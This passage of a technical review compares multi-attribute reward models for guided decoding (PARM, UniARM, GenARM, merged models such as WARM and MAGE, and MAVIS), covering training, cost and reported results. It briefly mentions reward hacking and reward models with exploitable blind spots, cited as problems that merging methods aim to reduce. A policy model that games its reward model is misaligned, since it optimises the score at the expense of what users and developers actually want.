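This part doesn't depend on the user's preferences. To represent the preferences, UniARM passes a short description of each attribute through the reward model's embedding layer, which turns text into vectors. The description of humour is "The response should be cheerful and amusing." If $o_i$ is the resulting vector for attribute $i$, the mixed preference embedding is $o' = \sum_i \alpha_i o_i$. Two small learned networks of matrices turn it into a scale and a shift:

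$$\gamma = B_2 W_\gamma A_2\, o', \qquad \eta = B_2 W_\eta A_2\, o'$$

$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other. A feature of 2.0 with a scale adjustment of 0.5 and a shift of −0.2 becomes (1 + 0.5) × 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. UniARM can only strengthen, weaken or offset features that the shared part has already produced, whereas PARM's preference-dependent term can extract new combinations of the input $h$.

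The number of learned parameters in UniARM doesn't depend on K. For the same 4096 × 4096 matrix, UniARM has 65,584, which is 16 fewer than PARM has at K = 3. *UniARM* describes this as higher parameter efficiency, but the difference is negligible.

Training also adds a second loss, computed on response pairs labeled by overall preference under the sampled preference vector. Every step includes a batch of these pairs along with the separate batches for each attribute. To produce the labels, existing reward models score both responses on every attribute, and the response with the higher weighted total is labeled as preferred. This second loss has a weight of 0.5 in the safety experiments and 0.2 in the assistant experiments.

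The overall label restores some of the information about the size of each difference that averaging probabilities discards, but it also brings back the problem of unequal spreads. In the two examples that *UniARM* prints, harmlessness scores range from −44.25 to 19.00 and helpfulness scores from −5.69 to 14.38. With equal weights, harmlessness would decide most overall labels unless developers normalised the scores first.

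The evidence for entanglement is indirect. On one of the printed prompts, PARM's harmlessness score was 12.31, −7.65 and 8.75 at harmlessness weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. UniARM's harmlessness score never fell as the weight on harmlessness increased. However, its helpfulness score rose from −0.36 to 2.67 as the weight on helpfulness dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, the kind of irregularity that *UniARM* attributes to entanglement in PARM. A small change in token probabilities can also lead to a very different response, so scores for single answers can't show whether features are mixed inside the model.

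### Results on two and three attributes

Both papers tested safety alignment, which balances helpfulness against harmlessness, on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. They trained on 8,000 examples, used Alpaca-7B as both the base model and the reward model's backbone, and tested eleven preference vectors. Chen and colleagues later reran PARM and GenARM as baselines for CAGE, their method that sets up a game between attributes. The table gives HV first and MIP second.

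| Method | Lin and colleagues | *UniARM* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 / 2.15 | 88.73 / 2.36 | 114.05 / 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34 / 0.80 | 97.68 / 1.78 | 110.66 / 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.38 / 2.59 | 108.95 / 2.75 | 102.64 / 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 / 3.58 | – |
| Maximum response length (tokens) | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |

GenARM's MIP is 0.80 in the first column and 1.78 in the second, although its HV barely changes. The shorter length limit could have contributed, but MOD and PARM had the same change in limit and their MIP rose by only 0.21 and 0.16. When a reward model of the same size steered Alpaca-65B, GenARM's MIP also differed little between the papers, at 1.81 and 1.99. The 0.80 therefore looks unusually low, which matters because Lin and colleagues report that PARM improves MIP by 223.8% over GenARM. By *UniARM*'s figures, the improvement is 54%.

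Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking. PARM scored slightly below GenARM on both metrics with the 7-billion-parameter base model, and clearly below it with Alpaca-65B (an HV of 221.96 against 262.23). Their MIP values are on a different scale from those in the other two papers, so they can only be compared with each other. Their PARM and GenARM runs also differed from the originals in some settings, such as the rank of GenARM's adapters.

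Chen and colleagues also built CAGE+, which runs one PARM-style model under several preference vectors and feeds the scores into CAGE's game. In the same experiments, it reached an HV of 176.60 and an MIP of 0.667, better than PARM but well below the 261.26 and 0.795 that CAGE achieved with separate ARMs. Replacing CAGE's separate ARMs with a shared model therefore lowered quality. It also gave up the saving in forward passes, since every extra preference vector needs another pass.

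The three-attribute task adds humour as an attribute and uses conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. The two papers use different models and very different length limits.

| | Lin and colleagues | *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Tulu-2-13B |
| Reward model's backbone | TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | Tulu-2-7B |
| Maximum response length (tokens) | 2,048 | 128 |
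| GenARM, HV / MIP | 44.38 / 0.93 | 97.37 / 1.07 |
| PARM, HV / MIP | 82.12 / 1.42 | 119.16 / 1.21 |
| UniARM, HV / MIP | – | 125.62 / 1.34 |

PARM's advantage in HV over GenARM is 85% in one paper and 22% in the other. In most of these experiments, the unified models also trained for longer than GenARM. They made two passes over the data instead of one on the safety task, and three instead of one in *UniARM*'s assistant task. Both methods made one pass in the experiment with the 85% advantage, so longer training can't explain that result.

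UniARM's further gain over PARM on the assistant task is modest, and because answers were limited to 128 tokens, it is unclear whether the gain persists in longer ones. Only 6 of the 36 preference vectors on this task gave weight to all three attributes. The other 30 used one or two, so the three-attribute results mostly describe two-way trade-offs.

### Which parts of the designs matter

Both papers also report results on the safety task for versions of their models with parts removed or replaced. All versions in the table have similar numbers of parameters. Those without a shared part have a preference-dependent part of rank 8 instead.

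| Version | Tested by | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal middle matrix, as in *Panacea* | Lin and colleagues | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PARM without the shared part | Lin and colleagues | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| Full PARM | Lin and colleagues | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| PARM | *UniARM* | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM without the shared part or overall loss | *UniARM* | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| UniARM without the overall loss | *UniARM* | 123.53 | 3.23 |
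| Full UniARM | *UniARM* | 129.16 | 3.58 |

Joint training alone doesn't account for PARM's higher HV. The diagonal version was also trained on all attributes together, but its HV is only about 2 points above GenARM's 99.34. The shared part adds 9 points to PARM's HV and 24 to UniARM's. UniARM depends on it more because, without it, UniARM can scale and shift only the frozen backbone's features.

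The change from PARM's design to UniARM's accounts for 14.6 of the 20.2 HV points between them, and the overall loss accounts for the other 5.6. The second gain calls for some caution because *UniARM* describes both the models that label the training pairs and those that grade the results as open-source oracles, but lists only one pair of oracles for this task. If they are the same models, the overall loss gives the reward model information about the scores later used to evaluate it. PARM might also improve with this loss, but the ablation doesn't include that combination.

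The tables give no error margins. PARM's HV differs by 4.4 points between the two papers, so differences of a few points within either paper's results may not be reliable.

### Beyond three attributes

The experiments with PARM and UniARM use at most three attributes. *UniARM* doesn't mention this in its limitations section, but it does note that its tests cover only human preferences, and it suggests other trade-offs, such as creativity against factual accuracy or reasoning performance against the amount of computation.

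Running time is the easiest to extrapolate to more attributes, because each token still needs one pass through the reward model. Quality is harder to predict, partly because training has to cover many more combinations of weights. If training samples preference vectors uniformly, one attribute has more than half the weight in 75% of them with 3 attributes, but in only 2% with 10. A user who puts most of the weight on harmlessness would then be asking for a balance that was rare in training.

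Developers can draw the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to sample weights that sum to one, and set its concentration to favour either extreme or balanced vectors. For PARM, Chen and colleagues used a concentration of 0.5, which favours extreme vectors. With ten attributes, this would raise the share of vectors that give one attribute more than half the weight from 2% under uniform sampling to 15%.

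The best way to sample preference vectors during training may depend on the attributes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, studied language models that receive the preference vector in their prompt. Sampling mostly balanced vectors worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same approach made the range of achievable trade-offs collapse, and sampling near the extremes restored it.

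MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of preference vectors during training. It draws a batch of vectors, has the model generate answers, and calculates each answer's weighted reward. It then shifts the distribution towards vectors with below-average rewards and trains the model on the new distribution. This gave the best trade-offs on most of the tasks tested, but those tasks had at most three objectives.

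The same idea could train a unified reward model only if the sampler first subtracted the part of the loss that no model can avoid. When attributes disagree about a pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 at equal weights, while its loss can approach zero when one attribute has all the weight. A sampler that favored high raw losses would therefore concentrate on balanced weight vectors, whether or not the model needed more training there.

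The adapter's size could also become a limit. In UniARM, $A_2$ reduces the mixed embedding to four numbers at each adapted matrix. Ten attributes have nine independent weights, so many different preference vectors produce the same adjustment at any one matrix. Different matrices can preserve different information, which may be enough to distinguish these vectors across the whole model. PARM's middle matrix has 16 entries, so it can preserve more information about the weights. Developers could also raise UniARM's rank without adding many parameters. With $r_2$ = 16 instead of 4, it would have about 164,000 parameters per matrix.

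Training time still grows with K. PARM processes one batch per attribute at every step, and UniARM processes one more for the overall label. At Chen and colleagues' training speed, a ten-attribute PARM with two passes over each dataset would take about 32 hours, compared with 16 for ten separate ARMs. Developers can avoid most of this growth if the same response pairs have labels for all attributes. The model's log-probabilities for a pair are the same in all K losses, so one forward pass per response is enough, and training might take about 3 hours. But every pair with a harmlessness label would also need a humour label, which separate models don't require.

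Adding an eleventh attribute would mean retraining the whole model, which would take about 35 hours with separate datasets, compared with 1.6 hours to train a separate ARM. PARM's structure suggests that developers could instead freeze the rest of the model and train only the new attribute's matrix $M_{11}$, but Lin and colleagues don't test this. Existing preference vectors give the new attribute no weight, so their scores would not change. However, only 16 numbers per matrix would be trainable, and the frozen $A_2$ and $B_2$ may not carry the features that the new attribute needs.

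UniARM could accept a new attribute's description without further training, since the description is ordinary text. It is unknown whether the resulting scores would be meaningful. The published model was trained on only two or three descriptions at a time.

### Serving users with different preference vectors

With GenARM, users with different preference vectors can share a batch because the preference weights are applied only after the reward models have run. In a unified model, however, the weights affect the calculations inside every adapted layer. Neither PARM nor UniARM reports a test with several preference vectors in one batch, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

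Folding UniARM's adapter into the model's weights multiplies each row of an adapted matrix by its scale and turns the shift into a bias, so the folded weights suit only one preference vector. If 32 users have 32 different vectors and the software runs each version separately, an H100 must read a 14 GB reward model 32 times for every token, which takes about 134 milliseconds. Reading ten separate ARMs of the same size would take about 42 milliseconds for the whole batch. When memory reads limit speed, folding is slower than GenARM once a batch contains more different preference vectors than GenARM has ARMs.

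The alternative is to merge only the shared part into the model's weights and apply the preferences separately. In PARM, all users share $A_2$ and $B_2$, and each user needs only a 4 × 4 matrix for each adapted matrix, or 1,536 numbers in total for the 7-billion-parameter model. Applying the preferences separately adds about 0.2% to the operations for the adapted matrices. In UniARM, each user needs a scale and a shift for every output, which take 1.6 MB in total, about as much memory as three tokens take in the reward model's cache.

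Either version would let users with different preferences share a batch, but standard serving software may not support these calculations, and many small operations can take longer than expected from their number. Writing the weights into the prompt, as MAESTRO does, would avoid special software because users' requests would differ only in their text. Lee and colleagues tested this with language models that write the answers, so its accuracy in a reward model is unknown.

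A unified model's cache is harder to share across preference settings because the preference vector changes the keys and values stored for each token. If a user changes the weights during a conversation, the reward model has to process the whole conversation again. For 8,192 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 0.3 seconds at the rate used earlier. GenARM's caches remain valid because its reward models never receive the preference vector.

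The same applies to a system prompt that all users share. GenARM can store it once per reward model (K copies in total) and reuse those copies for everyone. A unified model needs one copy for each preference vector in use. For a 2,000-token prompt, each copy takes about 1 GB in the 7-billion-parameter model, so six fixed settings would need about 6 GB. If users can choose any weights they like, storing the prompt would help little, and the service might have to process it again for each conversation.

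## Merging separately trained reward models

A team that already has K separate reward models can combine them into a single-pass model without the joint training that PARM and *UniARM* need. If all K models started from the same pretrained network, the team can average their parameters, with the preference vector as the weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ contains all the parameters of the reward model for attribute $i$. With the preference vector (0.8, 0.2), a parameter that is 0.50 in the helpfulness model and 0.40 in the harmlessness model is 0.48 in the merged model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) used this kind of average for language models fine-tuned on different rewards.

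The merged model is the size of one reward model and needs one pass per token, so it saves as much computation and memory as a unified reward model does. But it combines models that were trained separately, while PARM trains its small matrices together so that they work when averaged.

If the reward models are LoRA adapters on one backbone, developers have to average the products $B_i A_i$. Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately produces cross terms such as $B_1 A_2$, which neither model learned.

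### Why the merged score is close to the weighted sum

Let $\delta_i = \theta_i - \theta(\alpha)$ be the difference between model $i$ and the merged model. For a given text, a Taylor expansion around the merged model gives

$$r(\theta_i) = r(\theta(\alpha)) + \nabla r^\top \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla r$ describes how the score changes with each parameter, and the matrix $H$ describes how that gradient itself changes. Multiplying each equation by $\alpha_i$ and adding them up removes the gradient term, because the weighted differences $\alpha_i \delta_i$ sum to zero:

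$$\sum_i \alpha_i r(\theta_i) = r(\theta(\alpha)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \dots$$

The left side is the weighted sum of the scores from K separate models, and the first term on the right is the merged model's score. The remaining error depends on the square of the distance between the models, which *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves for equal weights. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) shows that the weighted sum and the merged model's score are identical when the score is a linear function of the parameters. Linear heads on a frozen backbone therefore merge exactly.

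In a toy reward model with two parameters and the score $r = ab$, the error from merging grows with the distance that training moves the parameters. Both parameters start at 1. Helpfulness training moves them to (1.1, 1.2) and harmlessness training moves them to (1.2, 0.9), so the two scores are 1.32 and 1.08, with an average of 1.20. Averaging the parameters gives a merged model with parameters (1.15, 1.05) and a score of 1.2075, an error of 0.0075. If training moves every parameter ten times as far, the models become (2, 3) and (3, 0). Their average score is 3, but the merged score is 3.75, so the error is 0.75, a hundred times larger.

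Fine-tuning often moves parameters very little. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) found that they moved on average by at most 0.25% of their overall size with full fine-tuning, and 0.19% with LoRA. At such distances, the relative squared error of a first-order approximation was between 0.00001 and 0.001. But those models started from a network already trained on all the tasks, so reward models fine-tuned from a general language model may move further.

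Models with different starting points can fail to merge even when their outputs are identical. Suppose a small network adds the outputs of two hidden units. Model A multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 in the first unit and leaves the second at zero. Model B does the same in the second unit and leaves the first at zero. Both return 6 times the input. Averaging their weights gives a model that multiplies by 1 and then by 1.5 in each unit, so it returns only 3 times the input. Large networks trained from different random starting points have the same problem, because the same feature can end up in different places. New output heads can also cause this problem if they start from different weights, so Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, first trained one head on the frozen backbone and then started every reward model with it.

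Conflicting attributes can also increase the error. If two training runs each move the parameters a distance $D$ in unrelated directions, the squared distance between the models is $2D^2$. If the directions are opposite, it is $4D^2$, which can double the error. For two models at a given curvature, the second-order error is proportional to $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so developers should check balanced preference vectors first. They can score held-out responses with both the merged model and the weighted sum, and count how often the two rank a pair differently.

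### WARM and DogeRM

WARM introduced weight averaging for reward models, but used it to make a single reward more robust. Ramé and colleagues trained several reward models on the same preference dataset for summaries, varying the learning rate, dropout, data order and starting checkpoint, then took a plain average of their weights. In best-of-N, the merged model selected better summaries than either of the two best individual models. A language model trained by reinforcement learning with the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

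Ramé and colleagues also compared merging with an ensemble of separate models. The two had nearly the same accuracy on summaries from new language models. But when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on new summaries. In their best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments, they merged up to ten models but limited the ensemble to two because of the computation it required.

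Their explanation for the robustness also implies a risk in merging reward models for different attributes. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a share $p$ of the training runs learn has a coefficient of $p$ in the ensemble but $p^2$ in the merged model. Merging therefore suppresses accidental features that only a few runs learned. But a feature that matters only for humour may also appear in just one of ten reward models. With equal weights, its coefficient would be 0.1 in the weighted sum and 0.01 after merging. The real loss should be smaller because models fine-tuned from one backbone already share most of their features, whereas the simplified model assumes that each run selects its own.

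Later work still uses merging for robustness. To reduce reward hacking, *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a reward model with several expert subnetworks, then merges them into one ordinary network using learned merging weights. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that merged reward models still have exploitable blind spots.

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to combining different abilities. They merged a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned for mathematics or code, so they didn't need preference labels from experts in those subjects. They averaged the transformer layers, with a weight of 0.35 on the language model, and kept the reward model's output head. Adding a mathematics model raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. In best-of-16 on school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from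 35.3% to 40.5%, but accuracy on difficult chat examples fell from 47.6% to 44.7%.

DogeRM shows that models trained for different purposes can be merged usefully, but its merged model still gives one general score, so it doesn't test preference vectors. Merging also doesn't help with every pair of models, even when they share a starting point. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged a fine-tuned image reward model with its own base model, and neither preference accuracy nor visual understanding improved at any mixing ratio.

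### MAGE: merging the guidance and the base model

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested merging for multi-attribute steering. Its method, MAGE, uses value models, which predict from unfinished text how much reward the finished response will receive. MAGE merges the value models according to the preference vector and also merges several fine-tuned versions of the base model.

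An explicit value model has one output for every token in the vocabulary, so it scores all possible next tokens in one pass, like an autoregressive reward model (ARM). Its training uses complete responses that an existing reward model has already scored. At every position in a response, the value model learns to predict that final score for the token that came next:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V(x, y_{<t})[y_t] - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

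During generation, MAGE multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $e^{\gamma V}$ and picks the token with the largest result. The number $\gamma$ sets the steering strength.

An implicit value model needs no training of its own. Its value is the difference between the log-probabilities from a language model fine-tuned for an attribute and those from the same model before that fine-tuning. MAGE merges the fine-tuned models and leaves the earlier version unchanged. Each token then takes two passes, one through the merged model and one through the earlier version.

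Xie and colleagues found that merging versions of the base model, each trained on one attribute, can miss the best compromise. In their two-parameter example, one reward is highest at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1). Averaging these gives (2, 0), but the best point for equally weighted rewards is (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls faster than the first as the second parameter moves away from its best value. Their alternative, Bone Soup, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. Merging that model with one trained on the reverse mixture gives (2, −0.58), which is close to the best point.

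Since each model is trained on a mixture of attributes, the merging coefficients differ from the preference vector $\alpha$. If $B$ is the matrix of training mixtures, the coefficients are $\lambda = B^{-1}\alpha$. With 70/30 mixtures and a preference vector of (0.8, 0.2), the coefficients are 1.25 and −0.25. The negative coefficient moves the merged model beyond the first trained model, away from the second.

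The table gives the hypervolume (HV) for three attribute pairs. All the models have 7 billion parameters, and every row uses the base model merged by Bone Soup. In the ensemble rows, each attribute's value model runs separately.

| Value models | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.873 | 9.457 | 2.563 |
| Explicit, ensemble | 7.175 | 10.952 | 2.582 |
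| Explicit, merged | 7.036 | 10.088 | 2.501 |
| Implicit, ensemble | 7.118 | 9.647 | 2.636 |
| Implicit, merged by preference vector | 7.022 | 9.614 | 2.676 |
| Implicit, merged by Bone Soup | 7.168 | 9.654 | 2.724 |

Xie and colleagues describe the merged and ensembled trade-off curves for helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly identical, and the curves' HV differs by less than 2% when the merge uses the preference vector. On summaries, the merged implicit model is better than the ensemble under either merging rule. In the explicit results, the loss from merging is 7.9% for helpfulness and humour, but Xie and colleagues call the ensemble "slightly superior" there and give the loss as 1.9% for both assistant pairs. The 1.9% figure is correct for helpfulness and harmlessness.

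These percentages also understate the loss because most of the HV comes from the merged base model. For humour, the explicit ensemble adds 1.495 to the HV, while the merged explicit model adds 0.631, or 42% as much. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the merged model keeps 54% of the gain. On summaries, it does slightly worse than no value model. Some of this loss may come from weaker steering. Xie and colleagues expect merged scores to have a different scale from ensembled ones, but they describe choosing $\gamma$ for each task, not for each version. The results have no error margins, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful.

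Merging seems to help users get the balance they ask for, though the evidence is thin. Xie and colleagues compare every pair of preference vectors and report the share of pairs in which every reward changes in the same direction as its weight. On summaries, merging raised this share from 0.945 to 0.982 for the explicit models and from 0.964 to 0.982 for the implicit ones. Eleven preference vectors form 55 pairs, so the gains are two pairs for the explicit models and one for the implicit ones.

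With two attributes, merging the value models nearly halved the running time. Based on the number of passes, the expected saving was only a third, since an explicit ensemble needs three passes per token, including the base model's, and the merged version needs two. With ten attributes, merging would reduce the passes from eleven to two. However, Xie and colleagues tested merged value models only on pairs of attributes. Their one experiment with three attributes merged only the base model.

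MAGE is a poor fit for systems that need to keep the base model frozen, because it uses a merged base model. Xie and colleagues argue that a fixed base model is too hard to steer, because on the summary task its outputs stayed within a narrow range at every steering strength. But the explicit value models they used for this test were weak on that task. Even with a merged base model, the explicit ensemble raised the HV only from 2.563 to 2.582. The test therefore gives little evidence about how frozen base models would perform with better guidance. A builder can use MAGE's merged value models without its merged base model.

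### What still grows with the number of attributes

Merging saves computation during generation, but developers still have to train all K models. Xie and colleagues took about 22 GPU hours to train each explicit value model, so ten would take about 220. Developers also have to keep the original models to make new merges. Ten 8-billion-parameter models take 160 GB of storage, although they don't need to be in the accelerator's memory.

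Each new preference vector requires a new merge. Reading 160 GB from a drive at 5 GB per second takes 32 seconds, which is too long to repeat for every chat request. LoRA adapters are much quicker to merge. Ten rank-16 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter backbone take up less than 1 GB, and combining them takes about 6 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H100.

A service with six fixed settings can prepare six merged models, which take 96 GB. If users choose their own weights, the merged copies soon take more memory than the ten original models would. LoRA adapters offer a way around this, because the system can leave them separate and combine their outputs inside every layer:

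$$\Big(W + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i A_i\Big)u = Wu + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i (A_i u)$$

This gives the same result as merging and still takes one pass per text, since all attributes share one internal state. Users with different preference vectors could share a batch because only the multipliers $\alpha_i$ differ. Ten rank-16 adapters add about 5% to the backbone's operations. The key-value cache would still depend on the preference vector. MAGE doesn't test this arrangement.

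Developers can retrain one model and merge again without changing the others, which a unified reward model doesn't allow. The new version must start from the same network as before, or all K models may need retraining. Any mismatch between the models' score scales also carries over to the merged model, and developers can't normalise the scores after merging because the merged model outputs only their total. To find out which attribute caused a bad answer, they have to run the original models on it.

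### When the preference weights are fixed

Many systems never let users change the attribute weights. For example, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) describes combining a model's attribute scores into one reward with predetermined weights. When the weights are fixed, a developer can merge the K models once, test the result and deploy it as an ordinary reward model. The compute and memory needed to run it then no longer depend on K, and the developer needs the original models only for repairs.

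If the merged model ranks responses too differently from the weighted sum, developers can distil the K models into one instead. They score a large set of responses with all K models, normalise the scores, calculate the weighted total for each response, and train a new model to predict that total:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big(r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - \sum_i \alpha_i r_i(x,y)\Big)^2$$

This is the same kind of regression that trains MAGE's explicit value models, except that it uses the weighted total instead of a single reward. For token-level guidance, developers could use the weighted total in MAGE's loss to train a single value model that scores every next token.

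Distillation doesn't require the K models to share a starting point. They can have different architectures and tokenizers, and the new model can be smaller than any of them. Scoring 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each, including the prompt, with ten 8-billion-parameter models would take about 5.6 hours on one accelerator at the rate used earlier. Training a new 8-billion-parameter model for one pass over those responses would take another 1.7 hours. The new model will reproduce the original models' mistakes, and it may be inaccurate on responses unlike those in its training set.

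If developers change the weights later, they have to train the distilled model again, although they can reuse the stored scores and recalculate only the totals. Since a merge takes seconds, it makes sense to try merging first. If the merged model's scores are close but not accurate enough, it could serve as the starting point for distillation.

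## Making scoring passes smaller, fewer or unnecessary

Sharing, unifying and merging reduce several reward models to one network. With separate models, scoring N candidates of L tokens with K reward models of $p$ parameters each takes $2KpNL$ operations by the earlier estimate, and the delay depends on how many scoring passes run in sequence. Builders who want to keep the models separate can therefore save computation or time by using smaller models, scoring fewer attributes, scoring less often or processing the candidates together. Some methods need no reward models, but they can take more computation.

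### Smaller models

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) steered base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with one small value model per attribute. Each value model is a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama that predicts the final reward from unfinished text, as MAGE's value models do. Unlike MAGE's explicit value models, each gives one number per text, so the system has to score each possible next token separately.

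At every step, the system takes the base model's 40 most likely tokens. Each value model $V_i$ scores the text so far with each token $a$ added, and the system samples from

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i V_i(x, y_{<t}, a)\Big)$$

Here a larger $\beta$ means stronger steering. If two tokens have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and combined values of 1.0 and 1.2, a $\beta$ of 10 raises the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.83.

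A value model trained only on the base model's writing can undervalue good openings. An opening that could lead to an excellent answer gets a low value if the base model rarely continues it that way, because its average continuation is mediocre. MAVIS addresses this by training in rounds. In the first round, the base model writes a branching tree of responses to each prompt, and an ordinary reward model scores the finished ones. The training target for an unfinished text is the average score of its completions. In later rounds, the steered model writes the responses, so good continuations become more common in the data.

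Carleton and colleagues used two to four rounds per attribute for their 7-billion-parameter chatbot. They prove that every round improves the steered model in an idealised setting with exact values, but a trained network only approximates those values.

Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that fine-tunes the base model itself, on five attributes and two model sizes. MAVIS earned a higher average reward in eight of the ten cases. On helpfulness with the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, it scored 2.31 and PPO scored 2.10. The researchers name only one exception, faithfulness with the larger model, but in their results PPO also scored slightly higher on humour with that model.

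These results probably overstate MAVIS's advantage. Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS earned higher rewards than the baselines on the test prompts, so the test was not independent of the training. In the comparison with PARM, MAVIS raised the helpfulness reward by 36% and the harmlessness reward by 22% when each attribute had all the weight. But its value models were trained to predict scores from the same reward models that graded the answers, whereas PARM was trained on preference pairs. When a separate language model judged answers written with equal weights, it preferred MAVIS in only 52% of 200 comparisons, which is not distinguishable from a tie.

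Small value models save memory, but they don't necessarily save computation. Scoring 40 candidates with a 1.1-billion-parameter model takes 88 billion operations per generated token. An ARM with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion because it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. MAVIS can be quick for a single user, since an accelerator can process the candidates together and an H100 reads the value model's 2.2 GB of weights in about 0.7 milliseconds. On a busy server, where arithmetic limits speed, the larger ARM would take less computing time. Carleton and colleagues describe MAVIS's overhead as minimal, but they report no decoding times in their efficiency comparison.

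Scoring ten candidates instead of 40 would reduce the computation to 22 billion operations. Carleton and colleagues found that scoring fewer candidates can also raise rewards, but the output then differs much more from the base model's.

MAVIS keeps much of the independence of separate reward models, because developers can add a value model without retraining the others. But each attribute still needs an ordinary reward model to label the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter base model, generating data and training two value models took about 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with 17 for PPO on the same attributes. A value model also predicts how a particular base model will continue a text, so developers must train new value models for a new base model, whereas they can often reuse an ARM.

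The steering strength $\beta$ needs tuning too. For harmlessness and humour on the smaller model, Carleton and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 13 to 8 as the weight on harmlessness rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

To keep computation from growing with the number of attributes, the researchers distilled three value models into one network with three outputs. This network earned a higher combined reward than rewarded soups at five of six preference vectors. The researchers expected distillation to reduce accuracy but did not compare the distilled network with the three original models, so the size of the loss is unknown.

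### Fewer attributes

Two attributes whose ratings nearly always agree may not need separate reward models. In HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the first two are natural candidates for merging because a wrong answer is seldom helpful.

The correlation between two attributes' scores shows how much a builder loses by dropping one. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be standardised scores with correlation $\rho$ and equal weights. If the system keeps only $z_1$, the correlation between its ranking score and the original total is

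$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For normally distributed scores, the share of candidate pairs that change order is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This is 17% at $\rho = 0.5$, 10% at 0.8 and 7% at 0.9. Most of the affected pairs have similar totals, so the average loss in quality is smaller than these figures suggest.

Developers should measure how strongly attribute scores correlate across responses to the same prompt, since those are the responses the system compares. Across a whole dataset, helpfulness and correctness scores may rise and fall together because some prompts are easier than others. An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. Politeness and harmlessness scores may agree on everyday questions but differ on courteous instructions for making a weapon, which a system that scores only politeness would favor.

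With more attributes, developers can look for a few underlying features that explain most of the scores. Let $S$ be a table with one row per response and one column per attribute. If $S \approx FB$, where $F$ has only $q$ columns, then

$$S\alpha \approx F(B\alpha)$$

A system that scores $q$ features instead of every attribute needs models only for those features, and it can convert any preference vector into $q$ feature weights. Reducing ten attributes to three features would save seven scoring passes. LoRe, a method for personalising language models, applies the same idea to people. It learns a small set of basic reward functions and represents each user's preferences as a mixture of them.

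A low-rank approximation keeps the largest variations in the scores, which are not always the most important. If only one response in a thousand is dangerous, harmlessness contributes little to the total variation and may disappear from the features. Errors are also harder to fix, because a feature mixes several attributes and no longer corresponds to one set of labels.

Some attributes don't need a learned model. A program can count words to measure verbosity, run tests on generated code or check that an answer is valid JSON. These checks need no preference labels and use almost no compute compared with a forward pass. Many of them work only on finished text, so they suit best-of-N better than token-level guidance. A rule also measures only what it was written to check, so a word limit favours short answers, including those that omit something important. Developers still have to put each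 check's result on the same scale as the other scores.

An attribute with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum, so skipping its reward model doesn't change the output. If a user gives weight to three of ten attributes, GenARM needs to run only three ARMs. The saving is smaller on a shared server. With 32 users who each choose three attributes at random, the chance that nobody in the batch needs a particular ARM is 0.7³², or about 1 in 90,000. The accelerator therefore almost always reads the parameters of all ten ARMs, although arithmetic and cache memory for the reward models still fall by 70%.

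The system can also set weights to zero by itself, for example by turning off humour for a question about tax. This requires a classifier or a gate like ArmoRM's, and a mistake by either removes an attribute entirely. Harmlessness is risky to skip because a harmful request may look ordinary. If a later message makes a skipped attribute relevant again, its reward model must first process the conversation so far.

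### Less frequent scoring

CARDS (Cascade Reward Sampling) runs the reward model after each segment instead of each token. The base model generates text until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens where one idea ends and another begins. The reward model then scores the text so far. The system accepts the new segment with a probability that rises with this score, and otherwise discards it and drafts another before continuing.

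Where a segment ends matters because ordinary reward models judge unfinished text poorly, as Nikulkov found. A segment that ends with a complete thought should be more like the finished texts these models were trained on than one that stops mid-phrase.

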